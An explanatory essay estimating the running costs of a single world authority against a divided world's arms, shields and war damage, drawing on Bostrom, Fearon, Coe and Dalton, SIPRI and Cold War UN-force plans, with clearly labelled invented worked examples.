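# What a single world authority would cost to run, compared with the security spending of a divided world

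## What would a single world authority have to pay for, and what would it replace?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A multipolar world, such as the present system of sovereign states, has several independent powers and no authority above them. These powers spend money on weapons and defences against each other, and sometimes they fight. A singleton would have no rivals to arm against, so people who write about the long-term future often count the saving among its advantages. But to stay supreme, it would have to pay for troops or machines that do their work, a way to detect rebellions early, and a way to keep its own enforcers loyal. The world would spend less on security under a singleton only if these costs were lower than what independent powers spend on arming against and fighting each other.

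The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who borrowed it from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he gave the top agency two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and it would have to pay both to police the Earth and to arm against the colonies.

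Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. He also allowed for a singleton with no central office. For example, followers of a moral code might treat each other better than they treat outsiders. If enough people follow the code, and they can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. A singleton could also arise if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values.

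These would not cost the same to run. A dictatorship over unwilling regions needs an army. The moral code needs very little central force but a lot of watching, since the followers have to know who has cheated. If everybody really did share the same values, there would be hardly anyone to watch. Bostrom himself warned against assuming that every singleton would have the rigidity and inefficiency of a large human bureaucracy, and he pointed out that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. (In a mailing-list post of November 1998 he had already said that the idea does not imply "a unity of mind" and has more to do with global efficiency. Efficient for what, he left open.)

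He claimed that arms races are costly even when they do not end in war, and that some types of singleton would incur substantial costs from additional layers of bureaucracy. He did not say which cost is larger or put a figure on either. In his account, the net result depends on the kind of singleton, its government structure and technology, and the severity of the coordination problems that only a singleton can solve.

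### The two bills

Both bills are easiest to compare as yearly amounts, in shares of world output:

- multipolar security cost = A + S + W
- enforcement overhead = F + M + C + R

A is arms: the forces that each power keeps in order to attack or deter the others, with the research behind them. S is shields, meaning whatever blocks or blunts an attack, such as missile interceptors, bunkers, fortified borders and the protection of computer networks. W is expected war damage, the chance of war in a given year multiplied by the loss that the war would cause. If the chance is 1 percent and the war would destroy half of one year's output, W comes to 0.5 percent of output a year, including all the years in which nothing happens. (A war that ended civilisation fits badly into this item. Its cost has no obvious upper limit, and any finite figure for W then depends on how much weight one gives to the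 far future.)

On the singleton's side, F is the cost of keeping enough force to defeat a breakout, which is an attempt by a region or group to build forces that could defy the singleton before it can respond. M is the cost of monitoring. C is the cost of the inspections, extra pay and rival units that stop the enforcers from pursuing aims of their own. R covers repression, rebellion and lost output: the prisons and censors, the damage from uprisings, and the goods people never produce because the authorities have jailed them, banned their work or frightened them into keeping quiet. The singleton is cheaper when F + M + C + R is less than A + S + W.

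R probably has a long tail. Bostrom observed that when one state among many has a ruinous economic system, several things can correct it: other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better technology may arrive from abroad. None of these would operate in a bad singleton. If it mistakenly banned a branch of research, for example, the whole world would lose the benefits, and no neighbour's success would expose the mistake.

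*Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (Lake, 1996) makes a similar comparison for security relations between states, which it places on a line from loose alliances to empires. As a relationship becomes more hierarchical, the expected costs of opportunism (partners who cheat or desert) fall and the costs of governing rise, and states weigh the two when choosing their place on the line. Lake illustrated the theory with the early postwar dealings of the United States with Western Europe and of the Soviet Union with Eastern Europe. A single world authority would sit at the far hierarchical end, but total costs could be lowest somewhere between the two ends.

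A + S + W leaves out some of the losses from a divided world. Political scientists use the phrase "costs of anarchy", as in the title of Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, for all the welfare lost because no authority stands above states to enforce agreements. These losses also include lost trade and some of the other problems on Bostrom's list, such as a wasteful race to colonise space. A singleton might be worth having for those reasons even if it cost more than it saved on security.

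There are omissions on the other side too. The economist Peter Leeson, in *Does Globalization Require Global Government?*, divided the cost of any state into three parts. Organisational cost includes the effort of reaching collective decisions and the harm those decisions do to people who lose out from them. Enforcement cost pays for police, armies and courts. Public choice costs come from self-interested rulers and from lobbies that spend resources to win favours. Enforcement cost goes into F and M, and the misconduct of officials partly into C. Leeson also expected that electing and running a world legislature for what were then nearly 6.5 billion people of very different beliefs would be enormously expensive. F + M + C + R excludes that expense unless it serves to keep the singleton supreme, and so understates the cost of a democratic singleton. Anyone who shares Leeson's expectation would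 have reason to add it as a fifth item.

A dictatorship would avoid much of that expense, since it does not need majorities. But Leeson argues that under authoritarian government, fewer people have to agree to a rule, so more people suffer from rules they would have rejected. Some of those people will resist, and the resulting increase in R will offset the saving on decisions.

The comparison includes only resources that somebody uses up or destroys for the sake of security, whoever bears the loss. It excludes transfers of money from one person to another. If a world dictator takes a tenth of everybody's income and spends it on palaces, the victims are poorer, but most of their loss is his gain.

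### Three accounting rules

Both a divided world and a united one need police and courts to deal with theft and murder, so only the difference in cost belongs in the comparison. The same applies to what states already spend on watching their own dissidents and keeping their own generals obedient. Leeson argued that policing costs rise with population, and that at world scale the diseconomies outweigh whatever a state saves by centralising its police and courts. This argument needs evidence that policing each person costs more when the top of the hierarchy is further away, because existing states already pay to police the same billions of people. Leeson offered an analogy with firms, which also have an optimal size, and described his assessment of costs as speculative.

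A singleton should not be credited with savings that rival powers could achieve by agreement. Bostrom's wording already implies this, because he weighed the extra bureaucracy against problems that *only* a singleton can solve. But an agreement is a real alternative only if it would hold with nobody above the signatories to enforce it. If every power would sign an arms treaty and then break it, the singleton should be credited with the savings the treaty promised. If the treaty would hold, its savings should be counted after subtracting the cost of inspection.

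Merchants can manage much of their trade without an authority above them. Leeson's main evidence against a world state was that they already settle cross-border disputes through private arbitration. In the early 1990s, at least 90 percent of international trade contracts contained arbitration clauses. In a 1981 survey, international oil traders reported that over 88 percent of their contracts went through without dispute and that private adjudication resolved 76 percent of the disputes that did arise, which leaves unresolved disputes in about 3 contracts in 100. This system is not purely private, because a 1958 United Nations convention, which Leeson stressed was voluntary, commits its signatories to enforce foreign arbitration awards in their national courts. More importantly, trade is an easy case. A merchant who cheats loses future business, whereas a state that secretly rearms may win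 a war, after which its reputation matters less. The benefits Leeson considered were in contracts and trade, so his verdict against world government does not settle the security question.

Lake later compared the defence effort of many countries and found that states in hierarchical relationships, under the protection of a stronger power, spend significantly less on defence relative to their output than other states do. They seem to give up some sovereignty in return for protection. This saves money without a singleton, but less than it seems to, because the finding covers only each country's own budget. The protector also has to pay for the protection, so some of A has only moved to the protector's budget.

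Economic theory suggests a worse outcome when protectors compete. In the model in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (2012), providers of security typically become rival lords, and their rivalry consumes everything that people gain from collective protection. Welfare can fall as low as it would be without a state, or lower. If independent states today behave like those lords, treaties will recover little, and most of A + S + W counts in the singleton's favour. Because the model describes how states began, it shows that such waste is possible but does not measure how large it is today.

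Creating a singleton has a cost separate from that of running one. Bostrom noted that creation could be costly and risky, especially if one nation attempted it by force while its opponents still had significant power, and that trying to prevent a singleton could be costly too. A one-off cost K is equivalent to a yearly charge of r × K, where r is the interest rate. If a singleton costs 20 percent of one year's world output to set up and the interest rate is 3 percent, the charge is 0.6 percent of output every year, however long the singleton lasts. People deciding whether to create a singleton should count this charge as part of its cost. Once a singleton exists, the setup cost has already been spent, so only the running cost matters in deciding whether to keep it.

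### An invented example

Every figure here is made up to show the arithmetic, and all are percentages of annual world output. Police and courts for ordinary crime cost 1.5 percent under each arrangement, so they do not appear.

| | Divided world, no treaty | Divided world, arms treaty | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms (A) | 3.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Shields (S) | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Expected war damage (W) | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
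| Treaty inspection | – | 0.1 | – |
| Force kept (F) | – | – | 1.0 |
| Monitoring (M) | – | – | 0.8 |
| Control of the enforcers (C) | – | – | 0.4 |
| Repression, rebellion, lost output (R) | – | – | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

In the left-hand column, the singleton has a gross saving of 4.0 a year because it ends arms races, shields and wars between states. Subtracting its enforcement overhead of 3.4 leaves 0.6. If the rivals could have agreed on a treaty that holds, the overhead should be compared with 2.9 instead of 4.0, and the singleton loses 0.5 a year. A creation cost of the size above would add another 0.6 to that loss.

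The answer changes easily with the assumptions. If the singleton is popular and R is only 0.4, its total falls to 2.6, which is 0.3 below the treaty's, but adding the 0.6 for creating it puts it 0.3 above. If R is 1.2 again but war is five times as likely, W rises to 2.5 without a treaty and, if the treaty still removes a fifth of the danger, to 2.0 with one. The singleton's total of 3.4 is then 1.1 below the treaty world's 4.5, or 0.5 below after adding the cost of creating it.

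## How much does a divided world spend on arms and shields, and how much could one authority save?

Military spending is the easiest of a divided world's security costs to measure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps the standard count, and SIPRI (2026) reported that governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025. That was $352 per person and 2.5 percent of world output, the highest share since 2009. The United States, China and Russia together spent 51 percent of the total, and the top 15 countries spent 80 percent.

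World military spending is likely to grow. In June 2025 the members of NATO, who account for 55 percent of the total, agreed to raise their spending target from 2 to 5 percent of output by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent going to core military purposes. Only Poland and Latvia spent more than 3.5 percent in 2025.

SIPRI's count covers soldiers' pay and pensions, weapons, military research, military space programmes, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for combat. It leaves out civil defence and veterans' benefits. The 2.5 percent therefore already includes missile interceptors but not bunkers for civilians. Adding a separate figure for shields would count the interceptors twice if that figure included them.

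### The price of a shield

The clearest recent cost estimate for a shield comes from the United States, where President Trump has ordered a national missile defence called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system of the kind he described would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Trump had said $175 billion. Hussein (2026), writing for the Associated Press, noted that the office called its estimate "one illustrative approach" and did not claim to cost a specific proposal, so the two figures may be for different systems.

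Most of the money for the Golden Dome missile defense system would go to satellites that attack missiles in the first few minutes of flight. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, the Congressional Budget Office assumed 7,800 of them at $22 million each. They have to fly low to be close enough to their targets, and air drag at that height limits their life to five years. The United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year, at a cost of about $35 billion.

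For this money, Golden Dome's space layer could engage 10 targets at a time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) quotes the Congressional Budget Office's warning that the system "would not be an impenetrable shield" and could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

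A missile shield that costs $1.2 trillion over 20 years averages $60 billion a year. That is about 6 percent of what the United States spent on its military in 2025, and about 0.05 percent of world output. If five powers each built one, together they would spend about 0.25 percent of world output a year. Rivals' responses may cost more than the shields themselves. A rival can overwhelm a shield that engages 10 targets at once by building more missiles, and then both sides have paid for more weapons without either becoming safer.

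### Police, prisons and guards

States also spend heavily on security within their borders. The *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026), from the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney, puts the economic impact of the military in 2025 at $9.5 trillion and that of internal security (police, courts and prisons) at $6.4 trillion. It estimates the impact of all violence, including murder and suicide, at $21.8 trillion, or 10.5 percent of world output.

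These totals are much bigger than SIPRI's, partly because the institute that produced them converts currencies at purchasing power parity, valuing a rupee or a yuan by what it buys at home. A soldier in India costs many more dollars by this measure than at the market exchange rate. The conversion changes the dollar figure a good deal but has little effect on spending as a share of output.

The other reason, which does distort the comparison, is a multiplier. The institute assumes that every dollar saved on containing violence would produce another dollar of economic activity, so it doubles every direct cost. Its table of national spending lists $1,874 billion for the United States, almost twice SIPRI's $954 billion. Without the multiplier, the world's military cost is $4.7 trillion, or 2.3 percent of output, which is close to SIPRI's share. Internal security costs $3.2 trillion, or 1.5 percent.

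The multiplier is based on the idea that money spent on schools or roads leads to more further spending than money spent on the army. This may be true in a country with many idle workers. Where nearly everyone has a job, people who stop making tanks can make other things of equal value, but total output doesn't rise. In any case, anyone who doubles the savings should also double the cost of the single authority's soldiers and inspectors, so the multiplier doesn't change which side is cheaper.

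A singleton would save little of the 1.5 percent, since it would need police and courts too. It would also save little on most of what the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call "guard labour", which is work that enforces claims and keeps order without adding to the goods people have to share. They count workplace supervisors as well as police and soldiers, and companies would still want guards and supervisors under a world government. The nearest item in the institute's accounts is private security, at $758 billion before the multiplier, or 0.4 percent of output.

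South America, where states spend relatively little on preparing to fight each other, shows that a region can still spend heavily on internal and private security. Such security makes up 38 percent of the region's total cost from violence, and the military makes up 20 percent. In the Middle East and North Africa the proportions are 27 and 58 percent. But South America has a lot of violent crime, so its police budgets are a poor guide to what a peaceful world state would spend.

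### Arming has cost more than fighting

The political scientists Coe and Dalton concluded in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war from 1960 to 2008, contrary to the common assumption that peacetime armies cost little by comparison.

They measured the cost of arming by each country's military spending, which they think understates it. A government that conscripts soldiers pays them less than they would earn elsewhere, so the country loses more than the budget shows. The taxes that pay for an army also take money out of productive investment.

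The cost of war was harder to estimate, because researchers have data on battle deaths for most conflicts but almost never a full account of the destroyed buildings, disease and lost output. Coe and Dalton valued each death at 150 times the average yearly income in the dead person's country, which is roughly the value people place on their own lives when they accept more pay for riskier work. They then multiplied the result by a factor to account for the war's other costs.

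The factor came from the few wars whose full cost somebody had tried to estimate. In the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, Iraq's total cost was about 10 times the value of its battle deaths. For the United States in the Iraq War, it was about 34 times. Rich countries fight with more equipment and fewer people, so soldiers' deaths make up a smaller share of their losses. Coe and Dalton drew a straight line between the two cases and used it to estimate every other country's factor from its income. Iraq and the United States both had unusually well-equipped militaries for their income, so the line probably overstates the cost of other countries' wars.

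They also tried a harsher method that gives every country poorer than Iraq the Iraqi factor, and every country between Iraq and the United States the full American one. Finally, they counted some wartime military spending as a cost of war rather than of arming, since countries would not have spent all of it in peacetime. They reclassified 5, 20 or 40 percent of it for limited wars and all of it for wars for survival.

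| How Coe and Dalton estimate war costs | Arming cost divided by war cost, no wartime spending moved | The same, with 40 percent moved in limited wars |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the known cases | 2.95 to 3.49 | 1.91 to 2.18 |
| Highest factor consistent with the known cases | 1.94 to 2.24 | 1.09 to 1.23 |

Arming costs more than war in every version, but the "at least three times" figure comes from the mildest assumptions, and under the harshest the difference is slight. The errors that Coe and Dalton know about mostly make the difference look smaller than it is.

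The paper is an unfinished draft, and one of its checks looks wrong. Coe and Dalton say that under the harsher method, both known factors would have to be too low by a factor of 4 before war cost more than arming. But doubling both factors doubles the cost of every war. If arming costs about twice as much as war under that method, doubling is enough to make the two costs equal. The conclusion that arming costs more than war is therefore less certain than the draft claims. It also depends on only two cases, because the calculations for Iran and for the American war in Afghanistan were not complete.

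The choice of years matters even more for a comparison with a singleton. The period from 1960 to 2008 leaves out both world wars and contains no nuclear war or large direct war between great powers. Ordinary wars in those years cost less than the armies that states kept in case of war, but the figures don't include the rare, enormous wars that those armies are mostly for. On the other hand, the war costs include civil wars, which are not a product of rivalry between states and which a singleton might face as rebellions.

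Coe and Dalton wanted a new effort at arms control and did not conclude that the world needs a single government. They argued that rivals can in principle cut their forces together, keep the same balance of power, and save the money. If they are right, a treaty could save much of the 2.5 percent, but that depends on why states arm.

### Why two states that could disarm do not

In Fearon's model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter attack, take territory, and get its way in disputes that stop short of war.

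Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, reuse Fearon's payoffs in a simple form. Each state has an income of 1 a year, spends *a* on arms and consumes the rest. The disputed issues are worth *g* a year, and in peace the two states split them. An attacker wins with probability *p*. The winner gets all of *g*, and from the next year on it also gets the loser's territory, worth *t* a year, and never has to arm again. The loser gets nothing from then on. War costs the winner *c* a year, which the model assumes lasts for ever to keep the algebra simple. Each state values next year's income at *δ* times this year's, with *δ* a little below 1.

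The two options are then worth:

- peace: (1 − a + g/2) / (1 − δ)
- attack: 1 − a + p × w / (1 − δ), where w = g − c + δ(1 + t)

Peace lasts only while it is worth at least as much as attacking. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling gives the condition:

δ(1 − a) + g/2 ≥ p × w

This is a simplified version of what Fearon calls the "war constraint". The two states can agree to limit their arms, but only down to the level below which one of them would gain by attacking.

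As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, g 0.2, t 0.5 and c 0.1, so that w is 1.45. Suppose each state spends only 2 percent of its income on arms. A rival that builds up quickly and attacks might then have a 90 percent chance of winning. The left side of the condition is 0.98 and the right side is 1.31, so the rival attacks. If each state spends 10 percent, a quick build-up gives the rival less of an edge, and its chance of winning might be 60 percent. The left side is now 0.91 and the right side is 0.87, so peace holds. The example ignores the one-off cost of the build-up. These two states can safely disarm to about 10 percent, but not to 2 percent.

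The same numbers illustrate the feedback loop that Fearon identifies as the source of the waste. With no arms to pay for, the left side would be 1.0, and a rival would stay at peace as long as its chance of winning was below 69 percent. At 10 percent on arms, peace is worth less to the rival because it too has to pay for arms every year, so a 63 percent chance is enough to tempt it. Each state has to arm somewhat more because arming has made peace less attractive to the other.

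Older accounts of the "security dilemma" attribute arms races to uncertainty, in which each state fears that the other may want its territory even when neither does. In Fearon's model, better information about intentions would not remove the problem, because both states know that either would gain from conquest if it were easy enough.

### What repeated dealings can fix

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can punish cheating. If one builds extra forces to push harder in a dispute over fishing grounds, the other can do the same the next year, leaving both poorer and the dispute unresolved. That prospect can keep both from starting, so repeated dealings can prevent much of the arming that states would otherwise do for leverage.

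Threats of future retaliation work less well against an attack meant to eliminate the other state, because a victim that no longer exists cannot retaliate. To deter such an attack, a state needs forces already in place. The cost of these forces remains however patient the two sides are, and only an authority above them both could remove it.

Suppose the two states in the example would each spend 15 percent of their income on arms without restraint, but could cut this to 10 percent by restraining each other. A singleton that abolished both armies should be credited with saving only 10 percent of their income, because the states could have saved the other 5 percent on their own.

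Nobody has measured where real states are between these two levels. The biggest spenders may be able to cut more than they do. The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, and an attempt to eliminate any of them would do the winner so much damage that w would probably be negative. The war constraint would then hardly limit them, and most of their conventional spending would be for leverage over allies, neighbours and disputed places such as Taiwan. Restraint could in theory eliminate that spending.

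In practice, these three states have dealt with each other repeatedly for decades and still spent $1,480 billion in 2025. One obstacle Coe and Dalton mention is inspection, because it is sometimes hard to check that a rival has cut its forces without learning things that would make that rival easier to attack. When an agreement fails for this reason, the savings it would have brought still count toward what the singleton could save.

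### When attacking becomes easier

The arms burden also depends on how hard it is to conquer a neighbour. Most scholars have held that the world gets worse as attack gets easier, because states have more to fear from each other and more to gain from striking first. Bressler and colleagues extended Fearon's model to test this by adding a parameter for the offence-defence balance. The parameter covers everything that helps an attacker or a defender apart from the quantity of arms, such as technology, geography and military doctrine. They also worked out what happens when the states go to war, whereas Fearon had concentrated on the conditions for peace.

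They found that welfare follows a U-shape. When defence is very strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and both states are well off. As attack becomes easier, they stay at peace but have to spend more and more to keep it. In the middle of the range, both states spend heavily on arms, and any war is long and destructive. When attack is very strong, war is likely, but it is short and takes a smaller share of each state's income, so welfare rises again, though not to its level under strong defence.

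Wartime spending peaks when attacker and defender are evenly matched, because extra divisions do the most good then. If attackers nearly always win, it matters most who strikes first, and a few more divisions make little difference. Extra divisions are also of little use when defenders nearly always win.

The gross saving from a singleton should therefore be smallest in a world with strong defences and much larger in one with moderate defences. A cheap shield that worked would make a divided world less expensive. The American system, as the Congressional Budget Office describes it, is expensive and unable to stop a large attack.

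Bressler and colleagues go further and argue that a shift in military advantage toward attack can leave states better off by ending a costly peace. One side wins quickly, and the two become one state that no longer pays for the rivalry. The paper's examples include Japan, where warlords fought from about 1467 until new weapons and better organisation let three successive leaders unify the country around 1600. Bressler and colleagues caution that governments have often expected a short war and got a long one, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941. They add that uniting by agreement brings the same benefit without a war.

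Using this result to argue for a singleton is a problem because the model assumes that enforcement costs almost nothing, which is partly why consolidation looks good. The winner never has to spend on arms again, and it pays nothing to occupy territory, watch for rebellion or keep its generals loyal, except to the extent that c covers these things. The model also has only two states, so no others can ally against the one that is winning.

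### How much one authority could save

A single world authority would not save the whole 2.5 percent, because states use their armies for much more than rivalry. Nigeria raised its military spending by 55 percent in 2025 while facing insurgents and extremist violence at home. Somalia has nearly tripled its spending since 2016 in its fight against the armed group al-Shabab. Military budgets also pay for peacekeeping, pensions, and some waste. South Africa's auditor, for example, is looking into about $900 million of irregular defence spending from past years. A world authority would still have to deal with insurgents and pay pensions, and it would probably still waste some money.

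Countries that spend little on their militaries offer a rough way to estimate the cost of rivalry. Mexico spent 0.7 percent of its output in 2025, Switzerland 0.8 percent and Indonesia 1.0 percent. If every country spent at these rates, the world would spend 0.7 to 1.0 percent of its output instead of 2.5 percent, and the difference of 1.5 to 1.8 percent would be the cost of rivalry. This estimate could be too low, since the three countries probably keep some forces with other states in mind. It could also be too high, since they may spend less because stronger powers keep order around them.

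A divided world also bears the cost of war damage. Before its multiplier is applied, the Institute for Economics & Peace's figures for armed conflict in 2025 come to about $790 billion, or 0.4 percent of world output, nearly all of it lost production and the cost of displaced people. The institute counted about 181,000 conflict deaths, with a direct charge of only about $167,000 each. At Coe and Dalton's rate of 150 times average income, each death would cost about $3.8 million based on the world average, and the total would rise to 0.7 percent of output. That is probably too high, because many of the dead lived in Sudan and other poor countries.

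These figures leave out the losses a war causes in countries that are not fighting in it, which can be large. The institute expects the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 to reduce world output by about 0.6 percent in its first year, mainly by damaging poorer economies far from the fighting. If the war resumes after the current pause, the institute expects a loss of $3.5 trillion, or about 1.7 percent of world output.

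At the low end, a single authority would save about 0.75 percent of world output a year, or roughly $0.9 trillion. This assumes that rivalry costs 1.5 percent, that treaties that hold could remove half of it, and that the wars of a typical year are mostly civil wars that would continue as rebellions. The half is a guess, since nobody has a good estimate of what treaties could achieve. At the high end, if no treaty would hold, all military spending is due to rivalry, and a single authority would end every war, the saving is about 3.2 percent, or $3.7 trillion. In a year like 2026 it could be close to 4 percent. If treaties fail but countries still need forces for other purposes, the saving on arms is 1.5 to 1.8 percent, which seems the most reasonable figure for the present world.

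That middle figure already leaves the world with armies costing 0.7 to 1.0 percent of output. The singleton's enforcement overhead should therefore exclude those armies but include any forces it needs beyond them.

None of these figures includes the chance of a war between great powers, which could matter more than everything else in the sum.

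## How large a force would a world authority have to keep?

A world authority would keep soldiers to defeat any region that secretly builds an army and to control places whose people reject its rule. Planners in the early Cold War thought mostly about rearmament and settled on forces of around half a million. Controlling unwilling populations could take thirty times as many soldiers.

### The Cold War plans

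In the summer of 1944 the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told his adviser Grenville Clark to work out how to stop all future wars. Clark, a lawyer, took up the task and wrote *World Peace through World Law* (1958), a detailed revision of the United Nations Charter, with Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes it as a minimal form of world government, meant only to abolish war. Under the plan, national armies would disappear in steps over ten years, leaving a UN Peace Force as the world's only military force.

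Clark and Sohn proposed a force of between 200,000 and 600,000 full-time volunteers, with up to 1.2 million part-time reservists. A United Nations expert report, *Economic and Social Consequences of Disarmament* (1962), put the world's armed forces at about 20 million people. The full-time force would have been at most 3 percent of that.

Clark and Sohn's proposed budget was also small compared with what governments were spending on their militaries. By the 1966 edition of *World Peace Through World Law*, according to a 1968 review, they had raised it from 2 to 3 percent of the members' combined gross national product. In their worked example, the United States would pay about 34 percent of the budget. The UN experts estimated that the world spent $120 billion a year on its militaries, or 8 to 9 percent of its output, so even the higher budget came to about a third of military spending. The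 budget also had to cover economic development, so only part of it would have gone to the force.

Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a force of similar size, about 500,000 troops, in *A World Effectively Controlled by the United Nations* (1962), a study for the US State Department. Unlike Clark and Sohn, he gave the force its own 50 to 100 nuclear missiles.

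Half a million soldiers is a small force for a whole planet. Baratta defends the Clark–Sohn plan by arguing that police powers would be enough, because world courts could try individuals, including heads of government, and nobody would have to make war on a whole country. That works if somebody can arrest the head of government, but if the local police protect him, the world authority would have to invade to make the arrest.

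The economist Thomas Schelling considered this problem in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), focusing more on strategy than on size. He asked what the force would do if a large country began to rearm, and why that country would believe the force's threats. Half a million soldiers could not have occupied the United States or the Soviet Union, each of which had roughly 200 million people. They would have had to stop the rearmament early or frighten the government into giving it up.

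Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, updated the Clark–Sohn plan and doubled its upper limits. They estimated that 800,000 troops would cost about $150 billion a year, with roughly a third going to pay and benefits. They compared this cost, which they put at $21 a year for each person on Earth, with the $234 per person that governments were then spending on their armed forces.

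| Plan | Full-time force | Reserve | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Sohn | 200,000 to 600,000 | up to 1.2 million | held by a separate agency |
| Bloomfield | about 500,000 | – | 50 to 100 missiles |
| Lopez-Claros and colleagues | 600,000 to 1.2 million | up to 2.4 million | none |

The gap between $21 and $234 overstates the saving, because countries would keep whatever forces they need for order at home. The cost per soldier, which works out at $187,500 a year, may also be too low. The United States spends over $700,000 a year for each of its roughly 1.3 million active service members. At that rate, 800,000 troops would cost almost $600 billion, or 0.5 percent of world output. A world authority's force could probably manage with less equipment than American troops have, as long as it faced no rival army.

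Lopez-Claros and colleagues argue that a large force would rarely have to fight, and compare it to a $6 billion fund that Poland arranged in the early 1990s to defend its currency. Speculators knew the money was there, and Poland never had to spend it. The comparison is right about deterrence but misleading about cost, because Poland could hand back the unused fund, while a world authority would have to pay, feed and re-equip its army every year even if it never fought.

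### Breakout

The force needed to stop a breakout depends on how much a region can build before the authority acts. Suppose a region produces 10 percent of world output and secretly diverts 5 percent of its production to weapons. It builds arms worth 0.5 percent of world output a year. An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If the authority takes six months to discover the weapons and respond, the region has built up 0.25 percent, and the authority needs a stock of arms worth 0.75 percent of a year's world output. If the authority takes two years, the region has built up 1 percent, and the authority needs 3 percent.

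In general:

required stock = superiority × region's share of world output × fraction diverted × delay

The required stock of weapons is proportional to the delay, so faster detection reduces the force the authority needs. At today's world output of about $115 trillion, the stock would be worth roughly $0.9 trillion for a six-month delay and $3.5 trillion for a two-year delay. The authority could take over some of these weapons from the armies it disbanded, but it would have to crew, repair and eventually replace them. If that costs a fifth of the stock's value each year (an invented figure), the annual cost is 0.15 percent of world output for the six-month delay and 0.6 percent for the two-year delay. The authority could therefore spend up to 0.45 percent of world output, or about $520 billion a year, on inspectors who cut the delay from two years to six months without increasing its total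 costs. That is about $29 billion a year for each month cut from the delay.

The delay before the authority acts includes the time needed for authorisation and warnings, as well as for detection. Under the plan by Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the force may act only in self-defence or with authorisation from the General Assembly or its executive council. Where possible, it must also stage a naval or air demonstration and issue a warning before using force. These are sensible protections against abuse, but if they take three months and the region keeps building at the same rate, the authority needs an extra stock worth 0.375 percent of world output.

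The region might build faster once inspectors had found its factories, because it would no longer have a reason to hide them. It could put 40 percent of its output into weapons, as countries did in the Second World War, and build eight times as fast as before. Each month without a response would then add 1 percent of world output to the stock of weapons the authority needed, compared with 0.125 percent for a month of secret building.

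The authority could respond by mobilising the other 90 percent of the world economy. If both sides devoted the same share of output to arms, it would outbuild the region nine to one, well above the threefold margin it needs. The region's only advantage would be its head start, which the authority could shorten by keeping a trained reserve and factories ready to convert. Schelling pointed out in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that abolishing weapons does not abolish the ability to make them again, so a war in a disarmed world could begin as a race to rearm.

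Where the authority keeps its weapons matters too. Suppose a fraction *h* of its stock *X* sits on bases inside the rebellious region, which seizes all of it on the first day. The authority has (1 − h)X left, and the region has 0.25 + hX, with everything measured in percent of world output. Threefold superiority now requires:

(1 − h)X = 3(0.25 + hX), so X = 0.75 / (1 − 4h)

With 5 percent of the weapons in the region, the authority needs a stock of 0.94 percent instead of 0.75. With 10 percent there, it needs 1.25. At 25 percent the formula breaks down, because every weapon the authority adds strengthens the region too much to restore the margin. Lopez-Claros and colleagues, following Clark and Sohn, would divide the world into 11 to 20 regions and keep between 5 and 10 percent of the arms and arms factories in each, so that nobody could gain a military advantage by seizing the local share.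 The calculation assumes that the garrison loses its weapons without destroying them or putting up a fight, which is the worst case. (It also ignores the possibility that the garrison joins the rebels, a problem of controlling the enforcers.)

All these numbers scale with the size of the rebellion, so three such regions acting together would triple them. A region with low wages would get more weapons for its money than the formula suggests, and one with less skilled engineers would get fewer. The ratio between the values of the two sides' weapons also means little when one side's weapons are far better. Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that Francisco Pizarro beat an Inca army of 80,000 in 1532 with 168 soldiers, who had guns, steel and horses. An authority with a comparable lead could manage with a much smaller stock of weapons, but a region that secretly gained such a lead could defeat an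 authority with a much larger stock.

An authority whose technology is far enough ahead can also get by with less monitoring, because it can safely detect cheating later. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare several ways of controlling technologies with military uses. In one, a single organisation controls the most advanced version of the technology, an approach many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. They think this "International Monopoly" would need less invasive monitoring than a system in which states develop the technology under inspection, though it might erode national sovereignty.

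Some weapons are also hard to inspect. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that inspectors can count stored explosives without weakening them, but cyber weapons depend on secrecy and lose most of their value once outsiders have examined them. A region would resist showing its cyber weapons to inspectors, so the authority would probably have to plan for a long delay.

### Troops to hold unwilling populations

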